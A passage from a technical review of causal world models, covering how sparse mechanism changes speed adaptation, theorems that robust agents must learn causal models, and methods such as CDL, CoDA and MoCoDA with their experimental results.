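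Le Priol and colleagues analysed a case of this kind, in which only one row of the effect's table changes, as when a puck slides differently on one patch of the tabletop. For K = 20, the causal model has to change 20 numbers and the reversed model 420. But the 20 changes are large and most of the 420 are small, and judging by the formulas, the two squared distances seem to be of similar size. In the experiment, the causal model had no significant advantage under the dense prior and a slight one under the sparse prior. The test was not very informative, since no model improved much with so little data.

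Distance is a limited measure because it depends on how a model encodes distributions, and the same distributions can be close together in one encoding and far apart in another. For normally distributed variables, Le Priol and colleagues prove that the causal model is at least as close after a change to the cause, but only in one of the two encodings they consider, and without the factor K. In their simulations with ten-dimensional variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after a change to the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after a change to the effect.

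A sparse neural network does not always have a shorter distance to cover than a dense one. A dense network that happened to encode friction in a single weight would have only a short distance to cover, however many inputs it had, while a sparse network that encoded friction in thousands of weights might have a long one. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so for them distance is at best a rough guide.

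### Choosing among predictors with a few new observations

The cases so far assume that the correct causal description is known and only needs updating. More often, the learner has several candidate predictors from the old environment, and it is unclear which still work. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how much new data it takes to choose among them.

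The setting is linear regression, where a learner predicts a quantity Y from d features. It has plenty of data from the old environment and n examples from the new one. Its causal knowledge is a list of feature sets, any of which might have kept its relation to Y. For each set, the learner fits one candidate predictor on the old data. A predictor's excess risk is its mean squared error in the new environment minus that of the best linear predictor there. Its risk margin Δ is its excess risk minus that of the best candidate.

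A learner that ignores the old data has an excess risk of about d/n, so it needs about d/ε new examples to bring the excess risk down to ε. Kostin and colleagues prove that the list can reduce this to about d, up to a logarithmic factor, if one candidate is good enough and every other candidate has a margin of at least

Δ ≳ log|I| / n,

where |I| is the number of candidates. For 20 features and a target of ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is the difference between 2,000 examples and 20. The second number does not increase if the target becomes stricter, because the new data serve only to pick a predictor that the old data have already made accurate.

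Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new data is less efficient, and may require margins of about √(log|I|/n). With 8 candidates and 100 examples, that is 0.14 instead of 0.02. Kostin and colleagues' procedure first fits a predictor to part of the new data and discards every candidate that differs from it by more than chance would explain. If no candidate survives, it uses the new predictor. Otherwise it blends the survivors into one prediction, discards those far from the blend, and repeats. The procedure also protects the learner from doing much worse than if it had ignored the old data.

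When margins are too small, no other method can do much better. Kostin and colleagues prove that with two candidates, if n is below a constant divided by Δ, every algorithm has a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least Δ/8 in some environments. This holds even with unlimited old data and a candidate that predicts perfectly. Whether the log|I| factor is necessary for longer lists is still open.

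Their worked example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The new group of patients differs by an amount t in both causes and in one of the symptoms. Three of the candidate predictors have these mean squared errors:

| Features used | Error in the new group | At t = 0.5 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
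| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.36 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses only the causes is never the best of the three. For shifts up to t ≈ 1.2, the best predictor uses everything, including the shifted symptom, because a slightly misleading symptom is still informative. For larger shifts, including that symptom makes predictions worse. In simulations, the procedure did well with only four new examples when the shift was small or large. At intermediate shifts, four examples were too few to reject the unstable predictors, but with eight the error was much lower.

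More generally, for linear models in which the change adds something to some of the variables, Kostin and colleagues show that the errors of the unstable predictors grow with t², so the number of examples needed to rule them out falls as 1/t². Le Priol and colleagues found that larger changes take longer to learn, because their learner has to correct the failed predictors rather than only recognise which ones have failed.

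In a world model, the inputs come before the outputs, so they cannot include effects of the next state. If the model also observes every direct cause, those causes alone give the best possible prediction. The trade-off returns when a cause is hidden. If nobody records whether someone waxed the table, the mug is a useful sign of wax, and a predictor that ignores it will be less accurate for as long as the mug and the wax go together.

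The causal part of this analysis also assumes that the mechanism of Y has not changed, so the procedure helps only with mechanisms that stayed the same. The padded puck's mechanism has changed, so every candidate from the old environment would be wrong, and the procedure would have to relearn the mechanism from the new data alone.

Knowing that a change is sparse does not necessarily shorten the list of candidate feature sets. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which the learner knows the whole causal graph, all features but one are direct causes of Y, and only the mechanism of the remaining feature has changed. Depending on how it changed, more than half of all possible feature sets could be the best choice. With 10 features, the list must include at least 513 of the 1,024 possible sets.

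The researchers also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarisers and sensors whose causal graph is known. The predictor trained on all the old data had the largest error. The new procedure had a low error with few examples, and with more examples it did better than picking the best-scoring candidate. The team chose the settings that worked best in practice, and these may not satisfy the conditions of the theorem.

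### Reusing mechanisms in new combinations

A new environment may also contain familiar mechanisms in unfamiliar places. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with digits. In the old environment, Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and in the new one it is X₃ − X₂ plus the same noise. No set of features keeps its relation to Y, so the learner of the previous section would have nothing to reuse. But the mechanism, subtraction, is the same. A learner given this information can train a subtraction module on the old data and connect it to the new inputs, without new data.

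For systems of this kind, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim bound the excess error in terms of N old and n new examples. Suppose each variable has v possible values and at most c parents, and every combination of values has a probability of at least p. If S of the mechanisms in the new environment also occur in the old one and U do not, the excess error is at most of the order of

S v^(c+1) / (p²N) + U v^(c+1) / (pn).

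The learner estimates shared mechanisms from the large sample N and new ones only from the small sample n. If one mechanism in ten is new, the part of the error that depends on new data is a tenth of what it would be if all ten were new. This is the most favourable case for the sparse-change argument, because the learner knows both causal graphs and which mechanisms are shared.

Without that knowledge, the learner can try every hypothesis about the graphs and the shared mechanisms, build a predictor for each, and use some of the new data to pick the best. If the new environment has L variables, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses grows roughly as L³ log L, and the search adds an error of about √(L³ log L / n), where n is the number of new examples. Adaptation is therefore fast only if L is below roughly the cube root of n. With 1,000 new examples, the limit is about 10 variables, and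 doubling it takes eight times as much data.

How many steps a task takes, and therefore how fast the learner adapts, depends on which mechanisms the learner already has. For example, one can compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. For numbers up to 1,000, the construction that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use takes about 3,000 steps if the learner acquired maximum, minimum and subtraction in the old environment. It takes about 30 steps if the learner acquired remainders instead of subtraction, although both sets of mechanisms can express the answer.

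They tested the short version on the digits 0 to 9. The old environment contained operations such as addition, multiplication, maximum, minimum and remainder, but none that computed a greatest common divisor. The new environment computed it with Euclid's algorithm, using five rounds of maximum, minimum and remainder, followed by a final maximum. Each operation had a 10% chance of producing a random digit. The learner had 50,000 old examples and between 5 and 1,000 new ones, which included the intermediate steps.

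Jalaldoust and Bareinboim measured the error in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a predictor gives the right answer less probability. After about 20 new examples, the search caught up with a learner that was told which mechanisms were shared, and it stayed within 0.02 nats of that learner from then on. A learner that used only new data was still 0.13 nats behind after 1,000 examples. At that point its most probable answer was correct about 74% of the time, compared with 99% for the search. Twenty examples is far fewer than the bound suggests, since L is 18 here and L³ is 5,832.

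A learner that pooled old and new data without distinguishing the operations stayed about 0.65 nats behind, so it gave the right answer roughly half as much probability. In another test, the final operation was a multiplication that the old environment did not contain. The search then only matched learning from new data alone, while the pooled learners were 1 to 2 nats behind.

### Conditions for fast adaptation

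**The change has to be large enough to detect.** Suppose a puck slides 25 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If a rubber pad halves that distance, the change is obvious after one or two pushes. If wear raises the friction coefficient from 0.20 to 0.21, the average slide shortens by 1.2 centimetres, and it takes about 70 pushes before this difference is twice the standard error. Missing such a small change does little harm. When observations are few, the harmful changes are the medium-sized ones, which are too small to identify quickly but large enough to spoil predictions.

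**The learner must already have accurate estimates of the unchanged mechanisms.** Le Priol and colleagues assume a perfect fit to the old environment. In the analysis of Kostin and colleagues, the errors left over from the old data have to be smaller than the margins the learner is meant to detect, so the amount of old data may have to grow with the square of the amount of new data. For 10 features and 50 new examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10 × 50² = 25,000 old examples. Because of the factor p² in the bound of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, making the rarest combination ten times rarer means the bound requires a hundred times as much old data, although they acknowledge that it is not tight.

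More data does not help if the learned mechanism is not the causal one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with a hidden common cause of X and Y. Only the mechanism of X changes between the two environments, yet the probability that Y = 1 when X = 1 rises from about 6% to 34%.

**The learner has to know what is shared, or have enough data to find out.** To test how accurate this knowledge must be, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim corrupted a growing share of the information about which mechanisms matched. With 100 new examples, the error of a learner that trusted the information rose from 0.74 to 2.85 nats, which is worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving all ten digits equal probability. The search, which does not use this information, stayed close to the learner with correct knowledge throughout. But an exhaustive search is feasible only for small systems. A neural network that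 approximates it was typically 0.1 to 0.3 nats behind when there was something to reuse, and no theorem yet shows that it finds the same solutions.

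## Does an agent that copes with changed environments have to learn a causal model?

In the arguments so far, the designer gave the learner a causal structure or a procedure for finding one, but some agents adapt to new tasks and environments without a built-in causal graph. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for a large class of decision problems, any agent that does well enough under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof uses only the agent's behaviour, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

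### Regret, local interventions and policy oracles

The setting has chance variables, which describe the environment, a decision D, and a utility U, the number the agent tries to maximise. The agent observes some of the chance variables before it decides. A policy π specifies the decision for each possible observation, and its regret δ is the expected utility it gives up compared with the best policy π*:

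δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π].

The environment changes through local interventions. A local intervention σ applies a function f to the value of one variable, regardless of the values of the others:

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

Fixing a variable at one value and adding a constant to it are both local interventions. The rubber pad is also one if the variable is the distance the puck slides, because the pad halves that distance however hard the push. Richens and Everitt use only local interventions because one can describe them without knowing the causal graph. By contrast, an intervention that makes Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X.

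A mixture of local interventions applies one intervention from a set, each with a fixed probability. For example, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of interventions that shift its value by different amounts. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables if they fix all the variables at once and mix over their possible values.

A policy oracle is a function that maps each intervention to the policy the agent would follow after it. The oracle is optimal if these policies have no regret, and δ-optimal if their regret never exceeds δ. It describes only the agent's behaviour, without specifying how the agent arrives at it.

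### The three theorems

The results assume that the agent's decision does not affect any chance variable that affects the utility, and that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Without the second assumption, an agent could follow one policy everywhere and ignore the changes.

Theorem 1 shows that a perfect agent's optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions are enough to work out the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of producing an exception. In one such exception, a variable changes only the spread of another variable and never the expected utility, so the agent has no reason to respond to it.

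Theorem 2 allows for regret. One can recover an approximate causal model from δ-optimal policies, and for small δ the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links.

Theorem 3 is the converse. Someone who has the causal model, with all common causes included, can compute the best policy after any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the model's variables. When the errors in the model's probabilities are small, the regret grows in proportion to them.

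The idea that an adaptable agent needs a model of its environment is older than the proof. As Richens and Everitt point out, Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 strictly shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. The theorem is commonly credited with the stronger claim that every good controller must contain a model of the system.

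### Reading probabilities off a doctor's decisions

The paper's appendix explains the proof with two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y, and a yes-or-no decision. In its illustration, X and Y are diseases that nobody can observe directly, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller. An observer knows how much the painkiller helps in each case and sees what the doctor does in different populations.

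The following numbers are invented. Compared with no painkiller, the drug is worth −1 point to a patient with neither disease, +3 to a patient with only Y, +5 to a patient with only X, and +10 to a patient with both.

Suppose a treatment cures everyone of X, and let p be the unknown proportion of patients who then have Y. The painkiller is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. If the doctor prescribes it, the observer learns only that p is at least 25%. To find p itself, the observer considers a mixed population. A proportion q has been through the treatment for X, and the rest have neither disease. The doctor cannot tell the groups apart, so the average value of the painkiller is

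q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

The doctor withholds the painkiller when q is below 1/(4p) and prescribes it when q is above that. If the observer sees the switch at q = 62.5%, p must be 40%. Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates the switching point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent makes the choice that is right for the second group.

The same method works for the other interventions, including the hypothetical ones that give everyone a disease.

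| Intervention | Value of the painkiller without / with the other disease | Doctor switches at q = | Inferred frequency of the other disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | −1 / +3 | 62.5% | Y: 40% |
| Everybody has X | +5 / +10 | 10% | Y: 80% |
| Nobody has Y | −1 / +5 | 55.6% | X: 30% |
| Everybody has Y | +3 / +10 | 16.4% | X: 30% |

Y is twice as common when everybody has X as when nobody does, so X causes Y. Y does not cause X, because X is equally common whether everybody or nobody has Y. The observer has worked out the direction of causation and all the probabilities from a single doctor's prescriptions.

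In larger environments, the proof works backwards from the utility. The observer starts with a variable that directly affects the utility, holds all the others fixed, and infers the variable's distribution from a switching point. Because the other variables are fixed, changing them one at a time shows which of them are its parents. Once the observer knows how the variable depends on its parents, it can use this to work out how those parents depend on their own parents, and so on up the graph. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition from the agent's side: to control the utility despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the utility's parents affect it, how their own parents affect them, and so on.

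An imperfect doctor may switch too early or too late. If the doctor's decisions may lose up to 0.1 points per patient on average, the first switch can come between 56% and 69%, and the inferred p lies between 36% and 44%. The procedure for imperfect agents adds an arrow only when such errors cannot explain the difference, so it never adds a false arrow but can miss a weak one.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments of this size, in which the arrow was equally likely to run from X to Y or from Y to X. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the allowed regret. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the procedure found the correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They computed the agents' policies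 from the true environments instead of training agents, so the experiment tests the decoding procedure, not whether trained agents contain causal models.

### How much robustness the theorems require

The agent has to do well after every mixture of local interventions, and these mixtures can produce any distribution, so a real agent probably couldn't fully meet this condition. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned a less complete model, but they do not prove how much such an agent must know. For example, a robot that copes with any amount of friction under the puck may know nothing about why mugs end up on the table.

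The theorems let the agent know which intervention has occurred. This makes them stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes would also cope with announced ones, simply by ignoring the announcement. (*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with agents that have to infer the change while they plan.)

A more serious limitation is that the policy oracle doesn't show how the agent arrived at its policies. An agent could start from scratch in every changed environment and learn by trial and error, as the doctor might. Its policies would still reveal the causal graph, but the information would have come entirely from the new data. Richens and Everitt's version for transfer learning allows for this, since it requires only that the training data and the data from the changed environments together be enough to determine the causal model. Zero-shot robustness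 therefore implies that the agent had the causal model before the change, but an agent that shows few-shot adaptation may have acquired part of it afterwards.

The theorems also limit the zero-shot robustness that training can achieve. Data from a single environment may not show which of two variables causes the other, as with rain and umbrellas. A learner with only such data cannot be robust to arbitrary changes in both variables, whatever its architecture, unless it makes further assumptions.

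### When decisions affect the environment

The 2024 theorems assume that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment. Weather forecasting meets this condition because a forecast does not change the weather, but pushing a puck violates it because the push moves the puck, whose position determines the reward. The theorems therefore exclude ordinary planning problems, which are the main use of world models. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these problems, since the condition served mainly to simplify the proofs.

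Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through variables in the environment. Their workshop paper from the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes an algorithm that uses the same switching points.

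The workshop version makes the strong assumptions that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows which variables the decision affects directly and by what mechanisms. In one example, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler. The observer must know in advance how the sprinkler and the rain wet the lawn, and can then infer from the agent's decisions how likely rain is in each month. For the robot with the puck, the observer would already have to know the mechanism that matters most.

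For sequential problems, Ceriscioli and Mohan largely avoid this difficulty. They consider two consecutive moments, fix the agent's policy at the earlier one, and treat the earlier action as a variable in the environment. The observer can then infer how that action affects the next state. The observer needs to know in advance only the effects within a single time step, and there are none if all arrows in the world model run from one moment to the next. However, they evaluate the later decision only by the reward at that moment, so their construction does not capture planning for a distant reward.

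The transition probabilities must also stay the same from one moment to the next. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system. If the observer applies the algorithm to two days in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated, it will conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

The algorithm is far too slow for large problems. Its worst-case running time includes a term n³b²ⁿ for n variables with up to b values each, which is about 10¹⁷ for ten variables with five values. Ceriscioli said in an AIhub interview, *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that no scalable version exists yet. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (2026), Ceriscioli also leaves the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents to further research. These beliefs may be wrong, so recovering them is a different task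 from recovering the true graph.

### New goals in an unchanged environment

An agent can also be general by pursuing many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such an agent needs an internal model if its goals are long and varied enough. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

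Their environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so δ is now a failure rate. An observer offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where the two options are incompatible. The agent's choice of action shows which option is more likely to succeed, and from many such choices the observer can estimate the probability P of any transition. The error is at most

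√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the agent has a failure rate of 10% and its goals each contain 101 subgoals, the observer can estimate a transition probability of 20% to within 6 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.6 points takes about 10,000 subgoals. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the error with 101 subgoals can be almost five times the probability, so the agent may know very little about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned the transition probabilities at all.

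This theorem recovers the transition function of the whole state, which does not always determine the causal relations between the state's variables. Suppose that when a robot presses a button, there is a 50% chance that a bell rings and a lamp lights up before the next camera frame, and otherwise neither happens. The bell may switch on the lamp, or the lamp may trigger the bell. The transition function is the same in both cases, and the robot can pursue its goals equally well without knowing which is true. But if someone disconnects the bell, the lamp will stop lighting up only if the bell was what switched it on.

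The ambiguity disappears if variables influence each other only from one time step to the next. Someone who knows the exact transition function can then find each variable's parents by changing one input at a time. In that idealised case, an agent that can pursue enough goals also has the information in the causal graph, even if its environment has never changed. The ambiguity returns when time steps are so coarse that variables influence each other within a single step.

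| Result | What the agent must cope with | May decisions affect the environment? | What an observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Changes to the environment | No | The causal graph and the mechanisms behind the utility |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan, workshop version | Changes to the environment | Yes | The same, given the direct effects of the decision |
| Richens and colleagues | New goals | Yes | The transition function of the whole state |

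### Causal knowledge and causal architecture

Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one can compute the model from the policy. The agent need not compute the model or store it in any recognisable form. A long enough list of the best decision for each intervention would satisfy the theorem.

In the invented environment with four variables, the joint table and the sparse model can represent exactly the same transition probabilities, and an observer could work out the same causal graph from either. In this sense they contain the same causal knowledge. But the sparse model has far less to relearn when one mechanism changes, because its architecture uses separate predictors with few inputs. The theorems do not imply that a robust agent has this architecture, or that an agent with it learns faster.

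Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn the model if its training data do not determine it. They do not show that ordinary training produces robust agents.

Some networks develop internal models that nobody designed. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly, even for positions unlike those in the training data. Richens and colleagues, however, define a world model as more than a representation of the current state. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares predictive models directly and reports that one without a built-in graph was as accurate under unfamiliar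 conditions as one with a graph, provided that both could observe the full state.

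## Does leaving out irrelevant influences make predictions hold up in unfamiliar states?

An irrelevant variable can make a prediction wrong only if the model takes it as input. For example, if a mug has no effect on a puck and the model predicts the puck's motion without using the mug's position, moving the mug can't change the prediction. This is the simplest argument that causal structure gives zero-shot robustness, meaning that predictions stay accurate in unfamiliar states without further training. Experiments support it, sometimes by a wide margin, but most test little beyond changes to irrelevant variables.

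### How a dense model comes to depend on the wrong variable

Suppose a robot always gives the puck the same push. The puck slides 20 centimetres on a bare table and 30 on a waxed one, and during training a mug stood on the table on exactly the days when someone had waxed it. A simple dense model codes both facts as 0 or 1 and predicts

distance = b + w₁ · wax + w₂ · mug.

Any weights with b = 20 and w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit the data perfectly. The two inputs are always equal in the data, so gradient descent from zero changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount at each step and ends at w₁ = w₂ = 5. If someone puts the mug on a bare table, the model predicts 25 centimetres instead of 20. If someone waxes the table and leaves the mug in the cupboard, it predicts 25 instead of 30. A model without the mug as input would have to learn w₁ = 10, and would be right both times.

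A milder form of the problem can arise with hardly any co-occurrence. Suppose an irrelevant variable varies by about 0.01 in training and happens to get a weight of 0.001. It shifts predictions by about 0.00001, which is too little for training to correct. If the variable later takes the value 1,000, the same weight shifts the prediction by 1.

### Testing each influence given all the others

The reference method for removing irrelevant influences is Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) present in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*. They give the example of a room with a clock on the wall and two doors that a robot can open. A dense model, which uses every variable to predict each one, may mispredict door A because door B is at an unfamiliar angle or because the clock shows a time that did not occur in training.

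For each pair of variables, CDL measures how much worse the prediction of variable j becomes when the model loses variable i but keeps everything else:

CMIᵢⱼ = E[ log p(sⱼ′ | s, a) − log p(sⱼ′ | s without sᵢ, a) ].

CDL draws an arrow from i to j if this quantity, the conditional mutual information, exceeds a small threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per pair is enough under certain assumptions, mainly that the agent observes the full state, that variables do not affect each other within a single time step, and that every causal influence leaves a statistical trace.

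The test can miss a real influence when another variable closely tracks it. Suppose someone waxes the table on half of all days, and the puck reaches a certain line on 90% of pushes when the table is waxed and 10% when it is bare. If the mug's presence matches the wax on 90% of days, the test gives 0.146 nats for the wax and zero for the mug, so it keeps the wax and drops the mug. If they match on 99% of days, the value for the wax falls to 0.017. This is below the threshold of 0.02 that Wang and colleagues set for one of their environments, so the test would drop the wax at that threshold. If they always match, both values are zero and the test drops both variables, because each is redundant given the other. Wang and colleagues assume there are no such duplicates. The test would not work, for example, on a state that lists both the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of its hand.

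So the method needs data in which the wax and the mug don't always vary together. To get it, Wang and colleagues reward the data-collecting agent whenever a model with all inputs predicts better than a model with only the parents found so far, since this suggests that the graph is missing an arrow. In their robot environment, this reward made the graph only slightly more accurate than choosing skills at random did (90.2% versus 89.1%).

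CDL needs only one network per predicted variable, whereas a naive version of the test needs one for every pair of variables. The network turns each input variable into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest number at each position across the lists. Setting every number in one variable's list to minus infinity removes that variable, because none of its numbers can be the largest. With this mask, the same network can predict from all the inputs, from all but one, or from the parents alone, and training improves all three predictions together.

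The finished graph also shows which variables a planner can ignore. CDL keeps the variables that the agent's actions can affect, such as the two doors, and those that influence them, such as an obstacle in front of a door, and drops the rest, including the clock. This abstraction does not depend on any particular reward, so a robot that has learned to open door A can use the same model for door B. But the model cannot handle a task such as opening door A only when the clock shows one o'clock.

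### How CDL performed in unseen states

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. The "chemical" environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action recolours one object, which changes the colours of others according to a hidden graph. The positions vary at random and affect nothing. In the second environment, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three markers that interact with nothing. The methods they compared with CDL included three dense models (one large network, a separate network for each variable, and a graph neural network, which passes messages between all pairs of objects) and an earlier method that learns a sparse graph by penalising each arrow.

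The researchers tested the models in states where the irrelevant variables (the positions in the chemical environment and the markers on the table) had unfamiliar values. All the models predicted about equally well in familiar states. In the unfamiliar ones, CDL was nearly as accurate as before, while the dense models lost 60–90% of their accuracy in some of the complex environments.

Sparsity alone did not produce this result. Neural Production Systems, an earlier method, lets each variable depend on only one other at a time and uses the current state to choose which one. In the simplest chemical environment, its accuracy fell from 88.0% in familiar states to 35.7% in unfamiliar ones, while CDL scored 97.3% in both. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar values, which can lead the method to choose the wrong variable. CDL uses the same dependencies in every state, so an unfamiliar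 value cannot change them.

These gains are large, but a correct graph almost guarantees them. The researchers scored only variables that do not depend on the ones they had changed. A model that masks the changed inputs predicts those variables exactly as before, so the test measures whether the graph is right, not whether the mechanisms are accurate in new situations.

The size of the changes matters too. In the chemical environments, positions had a standard deviation of about 0.01 in training and 1,000 in the main test, which is 100,000 times as large. The graph neural network still did about as well as CDL at a standard deviation of 100 in the simplest chemical environment, and at 10 in the other two. In the tabletop robot environment, a far smaller change made it fail. The markers had stayed within an area of 0.7 by 1.0 units during training, and the test drew their positions with a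 standard deviation of 1, which puts about nine in ten outside that area. Dense models thus tolerated much larger changes where the dynamics were simple than where they involved a robot arm and contact.

The graph that CDL learned for the robot also contained only 61% of the real arrows, though 98% of the arrows it drew were real. It mostly missed the effects of collisions with the fixed and drifting cubes, which were rare in the data. In one of three training runs, the graph included a false arrow from a marker, and that run's predictions became slightly worse in the unfamiliar states. These figures come from the threshold that best matched the true graph, and a robot in an unknown environment would have no way to choose that threshold.

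When everything in an environment affects everything else, there are no irrelevant influences to leave out. In a small grid world where five objects of different weights push and block one another, CDL correctly learned a dense graph, and Wang and colleagues note that CDL has no advantage in this environment.

### Recombining recorded transitions

Adding examples to the data can stop an input from being misleading without removing it from the model. Suppose one push is recorded on a waxed table with a mug and another on a bare table without one. If the mug has no effect on the puck, moving it from the first record to the second gives two more valid examples: a waxed table without a mug, where the puck slides 30 centimetres, and a bare table with a mug, where it slides 20. A dense model can fit all four examples only with a weight of 10 on the wax and zero on the mug.

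Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, developed this idea into a method called CoDA. It relies on local graphs: a robot's two arms can collide, but whenever they are far apart, each moves independently of the other. CoDA takes two recorded transitions and works as follows:

1. For each transition, a mask function indicates which parts of the next state depended on which parts of the current state and action.
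2. The program picks a group of variables that was independent of the rest in both transitions, and copies it from one into the other.
3. It applies the mask function again and discards the result if the objects would now interact, for instance because two billiard balls have ended up next to each other.

Swapping m independent parts among n recorded transitions can produce up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 observations of three separate objects can yield up to a billion. The parts must follow the same rules wherever they came from. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one icy. Within either room, ground conditions and movement can be treated as separate, but swapping them between the rooms would produce false data.

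The mask can come from a rule of thumb, such as treating objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent, or from a neural network trained to predict the next state. In a task with bouncing objects, such a network gave poor results when the researchers used its predictions as extra training data, but helped when they used it only to decide which objects were interacting. Telling whether two objects interact seems easier than predicting what happens to them.

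The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of recorded play from a version of the video game Pong with two paddles and a ball. Some agents used only the recorded data. Others also used an equal amount of artificial data, made either by recombining the records or by generating transitions with MBPO, a method that uses a group of dense learned models.

| Recorded transitions | Success, records only | With MBPO data | With CoDA data |
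|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 66.6% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 77.8% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 85.0% |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the recorded data. But the game was the same in training and testing, so this result shows that the agent needs less data with CoDA, not that it is more robust.

The successor method, MoCoDA, was applied to a task outside the training data. CoDA can only exchange groups of variables that have no parents in common. In MoCoDA, Pitis and colleagues instead generate new starting situations, chosen so that each mechanism receives familiar values of its parents but in new combinations. A learned model with local graphs then predicts what happens next, and the agent trains on the predictions. Their example is again a driver abroad, but they treat the move as a change in which states occur. An American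 who has driven a little on the left in Britain, and a great deal in American cities, can combine the two kinds of experience to practise city driving on the left.

They first measured the accuracy of the models themselves, in a task where an agent moves around a square. In most of the square, horizontal and vertical movement are independent, but in the top right quarter each affects the other. The recorded journeys went only from left to right or from bottom to top. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100.

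| Model | Recorded states | New combinations | Random states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| One sparse global graph | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Local graphs | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

The dense model was the most accurate on familiar states. On new combinations, its error was almost seven times as large, while the error of the model with local graphs rose by less than half. The model with a single sparse graph also did better than the dense model on new combinations, even though its graph is wrong in one quarter of the square. Every model was much less accurate on random states and actions, where some mechanisms receive values they have never received before, and the dense model again had the largest error.

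In the harder test, a simulated robot with a long hook had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. Throughout its training data, it had swept one box and left the other in the middle. Agents trained only on this recorded data succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. With MoCoDA's artificial data, weighted towards an even spread of box positions, two learning algorithms reached 65% and 84%. They reached 15% and 26% when a dense model generated the artificial data.

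This is better evidence than the clock or the markers provide, because the boxes are the variables that matter for the task, and the comparison with a dense model isolates the effect of the structure. The test was easier than a real application because the researchers supplied the local graphs and used their knowledge of the final task to choose the weighting.

### Newer models that work from images

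CDL and MoCoDA start from a list of variables, while newer systems are designed to get a similar benefit from camera images. STICA, which Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025) describe in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, divides each image into five "slots" that tend to capture one object each, plus a fixed background. A transformer, a network that lets each item draw on all the others, predicts how the slots will change. The networks that choose actions and estimate future reward score each slot's relevance from 0 to 1, and slots with low scores have little influence on their outputs.

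"Causal" has a weaker meaning here than in CDL. Nishimoto and Matsubara state that they use it to mean dependence between slots, not causal inference. The scores affect only the choice of action and the estimate of reward, but in the world model itself every object may still influence every other.

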